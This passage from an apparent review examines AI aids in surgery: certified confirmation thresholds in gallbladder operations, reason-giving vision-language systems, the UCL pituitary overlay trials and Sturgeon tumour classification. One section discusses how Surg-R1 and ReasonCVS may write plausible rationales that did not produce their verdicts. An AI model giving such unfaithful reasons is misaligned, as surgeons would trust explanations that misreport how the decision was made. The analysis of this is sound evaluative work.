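The remedy is to make the 10% limit hold for disputed videos separately. During an operation nobody knows whether the video is disputed, because no panel has voted on it. The system therefore uses one threshold for every patient, and the developer needs the votes only to set it. Xiang and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Choose α, the highest acceptable error rate, and δ, the acceptable risk that an unrepresentative set of calibration videos makes the system look safer than it is. They set both at 10%.
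2. List the groups to protect. These are all insufficient videos, the disputed ones, and the insufficient videos from each of three camera makers and three countries. Sufficient videos form another group, in which the error is to confirm the view before the experts could see it.
3. Start with the strictest threshold. In each group, count the errors and calculate how likely it would be to see that few or fewer if the true error rate were α.
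4. If that probability is at most δ in every group, accept the threshold and try the next lower one. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

With 135 disputed videos, the system can make at most eight false confirmations. If its true error rate were 10%, it would make eight or fewer only 6.9% of the time, but nine or fewer 12.2% of the time. Its error rate on the calibration videos must therefore be no higher than about 5.9% to support a limit of 10% on new ones. If new patients resemble the calibration set, there is at least a 90% chance that the error rate is within the limit in every listed group.

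Small groups cannot pass at all. The best possible result is no errors in n cases, and a system with a true error rate of α would achieve that with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. A group can therefore pass only if

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

With both values at 0.1, 21 cases are too few (0.9²¹ = 0.109) and 22 are enough (0.9²² = 0.098). Lowering the limit to 5% raises the minimum to 45 cases, and lowering it to 1% raises the minimum to 230. The SAGES training set has 135 disputed videos, enough for the 10% and 5% limits but not for 1%. Endoscapes, a smaller public collection, has only 20 disputed videos in its development set, so no threshold would pass there even at 10%. Xiang and colleagues concede that 10% is lax for a check before clipping. A stricter limit would require many more videos on which experts disagree, and datasets that publish only the majority verdict can't be used to find them.

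In the operating theatre, the certified rule amounts to a higher threshold. The certification procedure gives a reason for how high to set it, which a conventional choice lacks. With a simple threshold at a probability of 0.5, one program falsely confirmed 14.8% of disputed videos and another falsely confirmed 26.7%.

### The locked test

Xiang and colleagues fixed their protocol, code, models and thresholds before they downloaded the test labels, and recorded digital fingerprints of the 34 files. No outside party timestamped the fingerprints, so readers have to trust the team's log. The team then ran the test once on the 300 videos, with these results for the main program:

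| | Standard threshold | Certified threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed videos falsely confirmed | 8 of 39 | 2 of 39 |
| Clear insufficient videos falsely confirmed | 17 of 199 | 5 of 199 |
| Sufficient videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Sufficient videos confirmed too early | 7 of 62 | 2 of 62 |
| All confirmations | 54 | 15 |
| Confirmations that were wrong | 25 (46%) | 7 (47%) |

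The standard threshold worked as intended on average, with false confirmations in 10.5% of insufficient videos, close to the 10% limit. Among the 39 disputed videos, the rate was 20.5%, about twice the limit, but with so few videos the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 37%. The certified threshold lowered the rate among disputed videos to 5.1%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 15.3%. This result is consistent with the 10% limit, but the test was too small to show that the limit holds.

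A check on the training videos is more reassuring for hospitals outside the dataset. Xiang and colleagues removed each camera maker and each country from the calibration set in turn, then tested both rules on the removed videos. The certified rule falsely confirmed about 5% of the disputed videos, compared with about 21% for the standard rule.

With this protection, the system stays silent in most operations where it should confirm. A milder method applies ordinary conformal calibration to each group and keeps the strictest of the resulting thresholds. With the main program, it confirmed two of the 39 disputed videos, the same number as the stricter method, and 11 of the 62 sufficient ones on time instead of six. But it keeps to the limit only on average over many possible calibration sets, so an individual hospital's set could produce a threshold that allows too many false confirmations.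 With the second program, the milder method falsely confirmed six of the 39 disputed videos.

### What "confirmed" tells a surgeon

Nearly half of the confirmations were wrong under either threshold, despite the 10% limit. That limit applies to the share of insufficient videos that are confirmed, not the share of confirmations that are wrong. The certified rule confirmed seven of the 238 insufficient videos in the test set (3%) and eight of the 62 sufficient ones (13%). Raising the threshold had cut both kinds of confirmation by about the same proportion. Five of the seven wrong confirmations were of videos that no expert on the panel had passed.

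A surgeon told that the false-confirmation rate is below 10% would probably assume that nine in ten confirmations are right, but in this test only about half were. If surgeons reached the view in 74% of operations, as the expert panel found in Tel Aviv, instead of 21%, about 93% of confirmations would be right at the same true- and false-confirmation rates. Both estimates are rough because they rest on 15 confirmations. Xiang and colleagues also tried to limit the share of wrong confirmations directly, but on the training videos they found no threshold that could guarantee keeping it to even 30%.

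The request to verify is even less informative. The certified system gave it in 285 of the 300 videos. The view was insufficient in 81% of those, compared with 79% of the whole test set, so the request should hardly change a surgeon's judgment of whether the view is sufficient. Naming the missing criteria would make it more useful, but when the team added this feature, it identified every missing criterion in only 15% of disputed videos.

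Xiang and colleagues describe the system as a conservative second check and a documentation aid, and write that a confirmation does not authorise clipping.

### How far the assumptions hold

The theory treats each panel as a random draw from interchangeable experts. In the SAGES challenge, software gave each rater a batch of 20 videos every two weeks, and Alapatt and colleagues do not describe the allocation as random. Differences in how strict the raters are probably matter more than how videos were allocated. If one rater is unusually lenient, a video may be "disputed" only because that rater saw it. That seems to have happened in Endoscapes, where a single annotator accounts for 18 of the 20 disputed videos.

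SAGES raters had to reach at least 75% agreement with expert ratings on an entrance test, which reduces differences in strictness between raters but does not remove them. The proofs can be adapted to a fixed panel whose members differ in strictness, but they do not cover panels drawn at random from a pool of such raters. Random panels are probably the closest description of the challenge, but outsiders cannot check this because the organisers did not release the raters' identities.

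The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration set. Even within the challenge, 29% of training videos were sufficient, compared with only 21% of test videos. The limit for disputed videos applies within that group, so a change in the mix alone would not affect it, but a change in what disputed videos look like would. Videos from the same hospital are not independent, which also weakens the guarantee.

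Treating the majority vote as the truth is harder to defend. The raters' confidence in their verdicts on the test clips averaged only 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard conformal calibration assumes that each case has a single correct label, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026), which describes an alternative that enters the same case several times with different raters' labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that a majority verdict discards information about how difficult a case is. Xiang and colleagues use that information to find the cases that need protection, but they still score the system against the majority vote.

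The exact form of the vote makes little difference here. Because the experts voted on each criterion separately, a video can count as sufficient even if only one expert thought it met all three. When Xiang and colleagues counted such videos as disputed, the standard rule falsely confirmed 12 of 46 and the certified rule four. More importantly, none of the public datasets records bile duct injuries, so nobody can tell whether the operations in disputed videos are more dangerous than others.

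No surgeon has used the system either. A confirmation might make surgeons check less carefully, and repeated requests to verify might lead them to dissect further or only irritate them. A better program would at least leave fewer sufficient videos unconfirmed. In the fitted model, perfect knowledge of expert opinion would allow a system to confirm about two-thirds of sufficient videos while keeping to the limit for disputed ones, though the test votes are compatible with any share from 39% to 81%.

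### Systems that give reasons

If a system outputs only a verdict, the surgeon has nothing specific to dispute. Several newer systems therefore also output reasons, usually using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text.

You, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Sum-of-Checks*, had surgeons break each criterion into smaller checks with fixed weights. The model answers each check for a single video frame and adds a short justification. Anything other than a clear yes counts as zero, and the criterion's score is the sum of the weights of the checks that passed. For the cleared hepatocystic triangle, the checks and one example result are:

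| Check | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle visible and in frame | 0.1 | Yes |
| Minimal fat or fibrous tissue inside it | 0.2 | No |
| Liver visible through it | 0.3 | Yes |
| No continuous sheet of tissue across it | 0.2 | No |
| Camera angle and exposure good enough | 0.1 | Yes |
| No instrument in the way | 0.1 | Yes |

The total of 0.6 is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the system marked the criterion as met, which matches the expert label. But it judged the triangle clear of fat even though the answer to both checks about fat and tissue was no. Half of the score came from checks on whether the camera had a good view. A surgeon can spot the contradiction immediately from this list, but not from the score alone.

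The method achieved a mean average precision of 34 to 37, compared with 30 to 33 for the best ordinary prompts on the same three models. You et al. used models available in February 2026, so newer ones may do better. The models were consistent in judging whether the camera view was good, but much less consistent on anatomy, which the decision depends on. The surgeon can see exactly how the answers add up to the score, but not how the model arrived at each answer.

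*Surg-R1* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the same name, trained specifically for surgery, that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It first describes the instruments and tissues, then how they interact, and then what this means for the operation. Jiang and colleagues report accuracies of 92.5% and 87.4% for the critical view, averaged over its three criteria, on images from two Chinese hospitals that supplied no training data. These averages obscure a weakness on the most important criterion, the two tubular structures. On that criterion, Surg-R1 scored 84.8% at the first hospital, where four other models all scored exactly 84.3%, and tied with the same four at 89.7% at the second. The identical scores suggest that the four models gave the same answer to every image, probably "not achieved". If so, Surg-R1 did barely better, or no better, than always giving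 that answer. The second hospital's test set was probably also very small, since every model's accuracy on each criterion is a multiple of 1/29.

Surg-R1 outputs only "achieved" or "not achieved", without a probability, so a hospital cannot reduce false confirmations by raising a threshold. Nor can it apply the method of Xiang and colleagues to these outputs as they stand.

Surg-R1's training does not ensure that its stated reasons are the ones that produced its answers. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, the correct labels and had it write the first 41,000 or so examples of reasoning. They instructed it to work forward from the image, but it still had the label. The next stage of training rewarded the right format and the right final answer, whether or not the reasons were true. Surg-R1 then produced most of the further examples itself, and the team kept those that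 ended in the correct answer. An example with a false description and a correct answer would pass every stage. Jiang and colleagues say that surgeons still need to validate the reasoning, and that generating it adds a delay.

Xu, Luo and Chen (2026), in *Structured Reasoning Agentic Framework for Interpretable Critical View of Safety Assessment*, describe ReasonCVS, a more accurate system that outlines the anatomy, checks the relations between structures and then writes a rationale. Its mean average precision on Endoscapes was 68.1, compared with 64.3 for the best earlier program. Here too, the model that wrote the training rationales was given the correct label. One surgeon rated 30 of the system's explanations and gave mostly high marks for clinical sense. Those marks measure how plausible the explanations sound, and a system can learn to write plausible explanations for verdicts it reached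 in some other way.

In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models use the image. They asked a model what a named instrument was doing in a gallbladder operation, and it was right 79.4% of the time. When they removed the picture, it was still right 72.6% of the time, because an instrument's name usually indicates its action. When they restored the picture but replaced the name with a neutral description such as "the tool", accuracy fell to 29.7%. Questions about the critical view name no instrument, so Shin and colleagues left them out of this comparison. The result shows that a correct and fluent answer is poor evidence that a model used the image, though it does not show that Surg-R1 or ReasonCVS ignores it. A similar test for the critical view could hide the tissue mentioned in an explanation and check whether the verdict changes.

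A surgeon can use a reason the system gives, even one that played no part in its verdict, if the reason is a specific claim about something visible. If the system reports that fat covers the neck of the gallbladder, anyone in the room can check this on the screen within seconds. A claim that the cystic duct is clearly identified is harder to check, because a surgeon who has mistaken the common bile duct for the cystic duct would look at the screen and agree.

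## Pituitary surgery: from simulator studies to the first patients

A team at University College London (UCL) has tested one type of anatomy overlay on still images, in simulated operations and, in 2026, in patients with tumours of the pituitary, a pea-sized hormone gland at the base of the brain. Few groups have tested the same idea at so many stages. Most of the studies measured whether the overlay helps, and only one set out to test how clinicians respond when it is wrong.

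### The sella and the arteries beside it

The surgeon reaches the pituitary by passing a camera and instruments through the nose into the sphenoid sinus, an air-filled space in the skull. The gland lies behind the back wall of this space, in a bony hollow called the sella. The surgeon opens the bone over the sella, then the membrane beneath it, and removes the tumour through the opening. The carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run along either side, and the optic nerves pass above. The sella is about 10 to 15 millimetres across, so cutting slightly too far to one side can tear a carotid and cause a stroke or death.

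Mao, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *PitSurgRT* that bone hides these structures, so surgeons have to infer their positions from the imprints the structures leave on it. The imprints vary between patients, and a large tumour or an earlier operation can distort them.

Before drilling, surgeons who doubt an overlay can check it in two ways that don't depend on how the bone looks on camera. With image guidance, they touch the bone with a tracked pointer and see the position of its tip on a scan taken before the operation. This interrupts the work, and the scan doesn't show whether tissue has moved since. They can also use a Doppler probe, which detects blood flowing in an artery.

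Mao and colleagues' program outlined the sella but marked each carotid with a single point, because the carotids are small and have poorly defined edges. On average, the points were about 54 pixels from where experts had put them, or roughly 2.7 millimetres by the team's own estimate of scale. The program scored 98% on a much more lenient measure, which counted a point as correct if it fell within 144 pixels. That is about 7 millimetres, or at least half the width of a typical sella.

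### Drawing the sella with and without help

In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people at four levels of experience to outline the sella on six still images. Each person first drew an outline alone, then saw the program's outline over it and could keep or change their own. The table gives the average Dice scores as percentages.

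| Group (six people each) | Alone | With the program | Drawings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% | 25 of 36 |
| Junior trainees | 72.1% | 80.1% | 25 of 36 |
| Intermediate trainees | 71.6% | 76.3% | 12 of 36 |
| Experts | 73.4% | 74.5% | 14 of 36 |

With the program's help, students and trainees scored higher than experts did, but that doesn't mean they knew the anatomy better. The program had learned from outlines that the hospital's own surgeons drew, and the scoring outlines came from the same process. Anyone who copied the program would therefore move closer to the scoring outlines, including their conventions about where the edge of the sella lies. Those conventions are partly a matter of opinion. When two consultants outlined the same images independently, their Dice score with each other was 85.2%.

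Participants also always drew alone first, so some of the gain may come from looking twice. And the team had picked clear images, with little blood or blurring.

The program's ordinary errors did some harm, although nobody planted errors in this study. Scores fell on 27 of the 144 drawings (19%) and rose on 73. Students' scores fell most often, on eight of 36 drawings, but experts' scores also fell on six. These counts don't quite fit the rest of the results, because 100 scores changed while participants reportedly changed only 76 drawings. Still, the proportion resembles that in the Japanese study of gallbladder landmarks, where reviewers judged 30% of participants' changes to be no safer than the original mark.

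Whether a drawing included the centre of the sella was a measure closer to the surgical task. Participants included the centre in 136 of 144 drawings without the program and in all 144 with it. Experts never missed the centre on their own, so the program could not improve their results on this measure.

### The simulator

Surgeons next tested the system on a physical model of the nose and skull base. *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*, a 2026 preprint by Khan's group, describes a first round in which surgeons thought aloud while using the system. The team used their comments to refine the foot-pedal controls and the display of the program's confidence. Nineteen neurosurgeons, 15 of them trainees, then removed simulated tumours with and without the overlay, in random order and at least two weeks apart.

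Assessors' average score for surgical technique rose from 17.3 without the overlay to 19.8 with it. The trainees accounted for the gain, while the four experts scored about the same either way. But the surgeons reported a higher workload with the overlay, 26.4 compared with 22.3. An aid that improves technique but demands more attention may be more useful in a simulator than during heavy bleeding. The trial did not compare good outlines with bad ones, and the team lists over-reliance among the questions for later work.

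### Which explanation surgeons prefer

The team then looked at what to put on the screen besides the overlay. They drew the overlay as outlines, based on a study of surgeons' preferences by Ramirez Herrera and colleagues, *Optimising the usability of AI-assisted augmented reality displays of critical structures during surgery*. Preference is a sensible place to start because surgeons will switch off a display they dislike, but a preference study can't show which display makes a mistake easiest to notice.

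The same limit applies to Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*. They showed 47 neurosurgeons one still image with an outline and five possible additions:

- a certainty score, one percentage for each structure;
- a certainty map, which colours each part of a structure by how sure the program is;
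- a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the program;
- a scene similarity score, a percentage for how closely the view resembles the training images;
- the two most similar training images.

The surgeons preferred the two certainty displays. On a five-point satisfaction scale, the certainty map averaged 4.18 and the certainty score 4.08, compared with 3.62 for the saliency map. When the surgeons ranked the options, neither the saliency map nor the similar images did significantly better than an outline with no explanation. One surgeon observed that a saliency map shows which parts of the image the program relies on, but not how certain its output is. Others found the certainty map too cluttered for live surgery.

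A percentage is easier to take in, but surgeons were unsure what to do with it. One asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Another expected to accept a score of 80 if the scores around it were in the 60s, but not if they were in the 90s. Khan and colleagues agree that somebody still has to establish which values are reliable enough to act on.

All the numbers and colours in the survey were invented, and the surgeons had no decision to make, so the survey could not measure how often they would follow wrong advice. Khan and colleagues also acknowledge that people can be satisfied with a display they have misunderstood.

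### Showing clinicians bad outlines

*Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, a 2026 preprint by Hudson and colleagues, describes the experiment that comes closest to the question. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery to one of two versions of the program, and 64 finished. The basic version showed only the outline of the sella. The enhanced version added an explanation of the program, its earlier publications and a label indicating how reliable each outline was. Participants outlined the sella on six video clips, first alone and then with the option of using the program. All but the last clip were ordered from the program's best performance towards its worst.

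After each clip, the clinicians rated their trust in the program from 1 to 7. Median trust was 5.00 in both groups when the program did best. When it did worst, median trust fell to 3.67 in the basic group and 3.00 in the enhanced group. So clinicians noticed much of the problem without labels, and the enhanced version made them somewhat more sceptical. The enhanced group still trusted the program less on the final clip, and some of that extra scepticism was misplaced if the outline there was good.

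Lower trust did not clearly improve the drawings, as the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly on either the best or the worst clip. On the inaccurate outlines, scores varied less in the enhanced group, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of 0.07 compared with 0.21 in the other group. Hudson and colleagues regard this consistency as a benefit. It may be, but scores would also bunch together if everyone copied the same bad outline. Checking for this would require comparing each final drawing with the program's outline as well as with the correct one.

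The description of the labels suggests that they matched the quality of the outlines. If they did, the experiment shows how clinicians respond to a bad outline with a low rating, but not how they respond to a bad outline with a high rating, which is more dangerous.

| UCL study | Participants | Wrong outlines shown | How often participants followed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images, 2024 | 24 | Only the program's ordinary errors | No separate count; 27 of 144 drawings got worse |
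| Simulator trial | 19 | None planned | No count |
| Survey of explanations | 47 | None | No decision to make |
| Trust experiment | 70, of whom 64 finished | Yes, the program's poorer outlines | No count among the main results |

Better evidence on this point comes from colonoscopy. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, had 21 endoscopists diagnose growths in the bowel from 504 video recordings, with and without a program's opinion. The program's opinion multiplied the odds that an endoscopist would choose the same diagnosis by 3.48 when it was right and by 1.85 when it was wrong. Wrong advice therefore still influenced the endoscopists, but less than correct advice did. They weighed the program's opinion against their own confidence, and endoscopists working with the program did better than either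 the endoscopists or the program alone.

This result is much more encouraging than that of the mammogram experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. The experiments presented errors differently, which probably matters. The endoscopists dealt with a real program's natural mistakes, which may fall on cases that people also find difficult, whereas the mammogram readers saw made-up errors after a run of correct suggestions. A surgeon about to open the sella might resemble either group, depending on how good the overlay has been over the previous fifty operations.

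### Skill when the program is off

If a program is nearly always right, clinicians may also lose the skill they need to catch its errors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks polyps on the live image, but used it only for some examinations. In colonoscopies done without the software, the share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

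The difference was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Three months is a short time for experienced endoscopists to lose a skill, so they may instead have paid less attention when they knew the software was off, which would be just as bad for the patient. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could also explain part of the fall. The result is concerning, and the study needs to be repeated with a proper comparison group.

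In pituitary surgery, the main worry is that trainees who have always had an outline to follow may never learn to recognize the anatomy from the bone itself. Every participant in the simulator trial called the system a useful training tool, but the main improvement reported was in performance with the overlay on. To show that the system teaches anatomy, a study would have to train one group with the overlay and another without it, then test both with the overlay off.

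### The first eight patients

In October 2026, Khan, Mao and colleagues published the results of the first operations in *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation*. One attending surgeon, Hani Marcus, performed them all with his team. The paper describes an IDEAL stage 1 study that follows the DECIDE-AI guideline.

The team had trained the program on 2,157 frames from 110 earlier patients. Two trainee neurosurgeons drew the outlines and a senior neurosurgeon spot-checked them. To measure accuracy before the first operation, the team trained on 97 of these patients and tested on the other 13.

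| Structure | Precision | Recall | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sella | 84.7% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| Carotid arteries | 54.3% | 13.6% | 21.8% |

The sella score is about as high as the agreement between the two consultants in the 2024 study, although the images were different. The carotid score is very poor. For every 1,000 pixels that the experts marked as artery, the program found about 136, and it wrongly marked about 114 others.

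The team had not set a formal pass mark, but regarded a Dice score of around 70% for the sella as a reasonable minimum. They then retrained the program on all 110 patients, and before each later session they added the trial's own patients to the training data. This makes good use of scarce data, but it also means that the published scores did not come from any version used in theatre, and that no version ran in more than two operations.

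| Patient | Version | What the overlay showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Sella only, wrongly extending over a carotid |
| 2 and 3 | – | Nothing; the computer failed to start |
| 4 | 2 | Sella accurate; only the centre of the carotid bulge marked |
| 5 | 2.1 | Sella and carotid satisfactory |
| 6 | 2.1 | Sella and carotid only partly correct |
| 7 | 2.2 | Sella accurate at its centre; no carotid visible |
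| 8 | 2.2 | Sella accurate; carotid better than in the previous session |

Both failures happened on the same day and had the same cause. After a reboot, the computer kept trying to start from a network instead of its own disk. A fault like this does little harm because everyone can see it. The surgeons operated as they normally would, and the team fixed the settings.

The error in the first patient was different because the overlay appeared to be working. The program marked part of the carotid region as sella, which could lead the surgeon to open the bone over an artery. That first version had no category for the carotids. The team added one for the fourth patient and enlarged the training set, and errors became less frequent over the series. The sixth patient, who had already had two pituitary operations, was still difficult. Surgeons would most like help with scarred and altered anatomy,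 but the program has the fewest examples of it.

No patient suffered an artery or nerve injury during surgery. Six deployments are very weak evidence of safety, because even if the true complication rate were 39%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no complications. Reviewers of the theatre recordings found no significant distraction of the surgeon, though the team was more curious about the screen during the first operation and when the carotid arteries appeared.

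Assessors who did not know about the overlay also scored the surgeon's technique from video. Scores averaged 27.2 out of 30 in the operations with the overlay and 28.6 in earlier patients. The overlay probably did not cause the difference, because the two operations in which the computer failed averaged 27 and several of the later patients had harder tumours.

The four team members who used the system gave it 4.8 out of 5 for feasibility but only 4.3 out of 7 for trust. Moderate trust seems appropriate for a program that misses most of the carotid arteries. The study lacks a record of surgeons' decisions. Khan and colleagues say they concentrated on the program's errors and paid less attention to cases where it might have changed the surgeon's decision for the better.

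### The screens, the pedal and the outline

The surgeon's main screen worked as it would in any other operation. The computer copied the picture from that screen, added the outlines, and sent the result to a second monitor that the team otherwise hardly used. If the program froze, the surgeon would still have a clean view. This is the best supported of the safeguards, because the computer did fail and the main picture did not depend on it.

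With a second monitor, the surgeon has to look away from the main picture to compare the outline with the anatomy. The overlay also lags behind the live image by 50 to 100 milliseconds, which the surgeons noticed in one operation. Residents and nurses can see the monitor too, and a resident may learn the wrong anatomy from a misplaced outline unless the surgeon corrects it aloud.

The overlay was off until someone on the team pressed a foot pedal. The team used it when finding their bearings, just before opening the bone and the membrane, which is also when they routinely use image guidance and Doppler. The pedal lets the surgeon form a view before consulting the program, as Saini and colleagues recommend for AI advice in general, but nothing enforces that order. An overlay that appears only on request also cannot warn a surgeon who feels sure, as the surgeons who cut the wrong bile duct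 in Way and colleagues' series did.

Drawing structures as outlines instead of coloured patches leaves the tissue visible, so the surgeon can check what is inside. But a thin line suggests that the program has located the edge, which is roughly true for the sella but not for the carotids. Mao and colleagues had earlier preferred points for the same reason. Instruments in the picture also distorted the outlines, and the carotid outlines flickered from frame to frame.

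### What the confidence percentage leaves out

A second pedal displayed a percentage beside each label, such as "Sella: 92%". For every pixel, the program estimates the probability that it belongs to a given structure. It marks the pixels it assigns to that structure and then averages their probabilities:

confidence = sum of the probabilities of the marked pixels / number of marked pixels

The displayed percentage averages only the pixels that the program marked. Suppose a carotid covers 1,000 pixels, and the program marks 100 of them with a probability of 95% each but gives the other 900 only 10%. The screen would show "Carotid: 95%" although the program had missed nine-tenths of the artery. If it gave all 1,000 pixels 10%, it would mark nothing and have nothing to average.

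Even a perfectly calibrated score of this kind can estimate only precision, the share of the marked area that is correct. It can't estimate recall, the share of the artery that the program found, because recall depends on pixels outside the outline. On the 13 test patients, a perfectly calibrated carotid score would have averaged about 54%, and a surgeon couldn't have learned from it that the program had missed 86% of the artery.

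The average can also hide the error that occurred in the first patient. For example, a sella outline might have 900 pixels with a 95% probability of being correct and 100 pixels over a carotid with a 60% probability. The average would be 91.5%, compared with 95% without the pixels over the carotid, and a surgeon is unlikely to react to a drop of three or four points. The system also smooths the average over time, which would make a brief drop look even smaller.

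A further problem is that a program can be confidently wrong about anatomy unlike anything in its training set. Khan and colleagues note in their survey that scores built from such probabilities reflect how ambiguous the picture is to the program, not how familiar it is. Methods that measure familiarity exist, but they often run the program several times on each frame, which is hard to do in real time.

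A certainty map would help with the misplaced strip, since the 60% region would show up in a different colour. It could also help with a missed artery, but only if it coloured the whole image, not just the marked area, and the program assigned the artery at least a small probability. A plain message that the program had not found a carotid might be more useful. The message would not always indicate an error, because in the seventh patient only the sella was visible. The surgeon would know that the screen offers no help with the arteries and that it is time to use the Doppler probe.

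Khan and colleagues correctly describe the percentage as a measure of the program's confidence in the displayed outline, not of accuracy. But a surgeon who glances at "92%" during an operation may forget the distinction.

### "Guided live" or a training tool

The hospital announced the first operation on 27 August 2026, three months after it took place. Iraola Iribarren (2026) reported in *World-first* that a 48-year-old man had become the first patient in the world to have brain surgery "guided live" by AI, and that the operation saved his sight. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* that software helped the team identify nerves and blood vessels near the tumour, while the team kept full control. Paone (2026) quoted the hospital in *UK hospital touts 'first use' of AI to support neurosurgeon* as saying that the AI supported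 a neurosurgeon in real time.

The scientific paper gives a more modest account. Khan and colleagues say they deployed the system as a training and educational tool, not as a primary decision aid, because the surgery is risky and the technology new. They had already called it an "educational adjunct" in their June preprint, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*. The trial's registration, as reproduced by Syfrah (2026), goes further and describes tablets for the residents and nurses "rather than the lead surgeon".

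The man in the news reports is probably patient 1, who was also 48, male and the first in the series. If so, the program outlined only the sella during his operation. It could not mark nerves or arteries, and it wrongly marked part of a carotid region as sella. His sight improved because the surgeons removed a tumour that threatened it, which they would have done without the program. The charity brainstrust was more careful than most and reminded readers that the AI did not perform the operation.

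The overlay could have influenced the operation even though it was described as a training tool. The lead surgeon's team could call it up just before opening the bone, when it could most easily affect a decision. The paper can't show whether it did, because nobody recorded what the surgeon would have done without it.

The claim to be first also needs qualifying, because a separate group, the AENEAS project, had already reported live use of anatomy recognition in pituitary surgery in an April 2026 preprint. Its software draws boxes around structures instead of tracing them. *Live image-based neurosurgical guidance and roadmap generation using unsupervised embedding* (2023), an earlier paper on this approach, describes how the program uses the boxed structures to place each video frame on a line representing the usual path of the operation, so the surgeon can see how far along the path the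 camera is.

Khan and colleagues stated in their June preprint that nobody had published real-time AI navigation in neurosurgery. In their October paper, they cite AENEAS and claim only that theirs is the first series with pixel-level outlines that also reports human factors and clinical results. They argue that boxes are too imprecise to help much with navigation, and that the AENEAS report dealt mainly with technical matters such as delay. They are probably right about boxes for the sella. But a loose box might mislead a surgeon less than a precise line in the wrong place when the program can barely find an artery, though no one has compared the two.

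The UCL team next plans to treat 20 to 30 patients at the same hospital, with more surgical teams. The registered outcomes include accuracy, flicker, delay, distraction, educational benefit and surgical results. They don't include how often a surgeon changed plan because of the overlay, or kept to a plan that conflicted with it. The theatre recordings already capture the overlay, so the team could measure this by asking the surgeon to point to the edges of the sella before and after pressing the pedal, then checking both answers with the Doppler probe.

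## Brain tumours: identifying the tumour type during the operation

How much of a brain tumour a surgeon should remove depends partly on the tumour type. Cutting closer to the tumour's edge removes more cancer but may damage tissue that controls speech, movement or breathing. *Ultra-fast deep-learned CNS tumour classification during surgery* (Vermeulen, Pagès-Gallego and colleagues, 2023) gives three examples. In atypical teratoid/rhabdoid tumour (AT/RT), a fast-growing childhood cancer, surgeons should try to remove the whole tumour, because the extent of removal affects the prognosis. Doctors consider diffuse midline gliomas with a certain mutation incurable, so surgeons aim to obtain tissue for diagnosis and protect the patient's quality of life. In medulloblastoma, total removal is little better than near-total removal.

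Surgeons often start operating without knowing the tumour type. MRI scans can't always distinguish medulloblastoma from AT/RT, and the standard molecular test takes several days.

The existing check is the frozen section, in which a pathologist freezes a piece of the tumour, slices it thinly, stains it and examines it under a microscope while the operation continues. At New York University this took a median of 31 minutes (Hou, Kondepudi and colleagues, 2026, *Intelligent histology for tumor neurosurgery*). It typically identifies only a broad category such as "embryonal tumour", which includes both medulloblastoma and AT/RT (Eelkman Rooda, Sie and colleagues, 2026, *The emerging role of intraoperative nanopore sequencing on the neurosurgical strategy*). Later tests sometimes contradict this result. Some patients then need a second operation, and others have had more tissue removed than necessary.

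### How Sturgeon reaches a diagnosis

Vermeulen and colleagues built Sturgeon, a program that classifies tumours by DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical tags on the DNA that differs between tumour types. The surgeon provides a piece of tissue about 5 millimetres across, and laboratory staff extract its DNA in 17 to 20 minutes. They load the DNA into a nanopore sequencer, which draws single strands through tiny pores and detects the tags as they pass. The data arrive continuously, so Sturgeon can start classifying while the sequencer is still running.

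In the time available, the sequencer covers only 0.5% to 4% of the sites that the standard laboratory test measures, and nobody can predict which ones. There were also too few nanopore recordings to train a program on. The team therefore simulated them from 2,801 standard profiles, which cover 91 classes of tumour and control tissue:

1. Reduce each site in a profile to "tagged" or "untagged".
2. Place imaginary DNA fragments of realistic length at random positions, and keep only the sites they cover.
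3. Vary the number of fragments to imitate shorter and longer runs.
4. Flip 10% of the remaining sites at random to imitate reading errors and mixtures of cells.

This produced 36.8 million simulated runs, on which the team trained four neural networks. Each network gives every class a raw score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a class = exp(z / T) / sum of exp(z / T) over all classes

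The team fitted T, a single number, on patients excluded from that network's training. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, which corrects overconfidence. This correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2 on simulated test runs.

The score of the correct class usually rises as the sequencer reads more DNA. Sturgeon gives a diagnosis only if a tumour class scores at least 0.95. A high score for control tissue counts as no diagnosis. The cut-off is fixed and applied to a calibrated score, but it lacks the statistical guarantee that conformal calibration provides.

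In principle, the final score could be less reliable than the calibration suggests. Sturgeon uses whichever of the four networks is most confident, and if a team acts the first time any class crosses 0.95, a wrong class has several chances to cross it first. The effect seems small in practice. When Vermeulen and colleagues repeatedly reshuffled real sequencing data from children's tumours, only 14 of 36,000 predictions were both confident and wrong.

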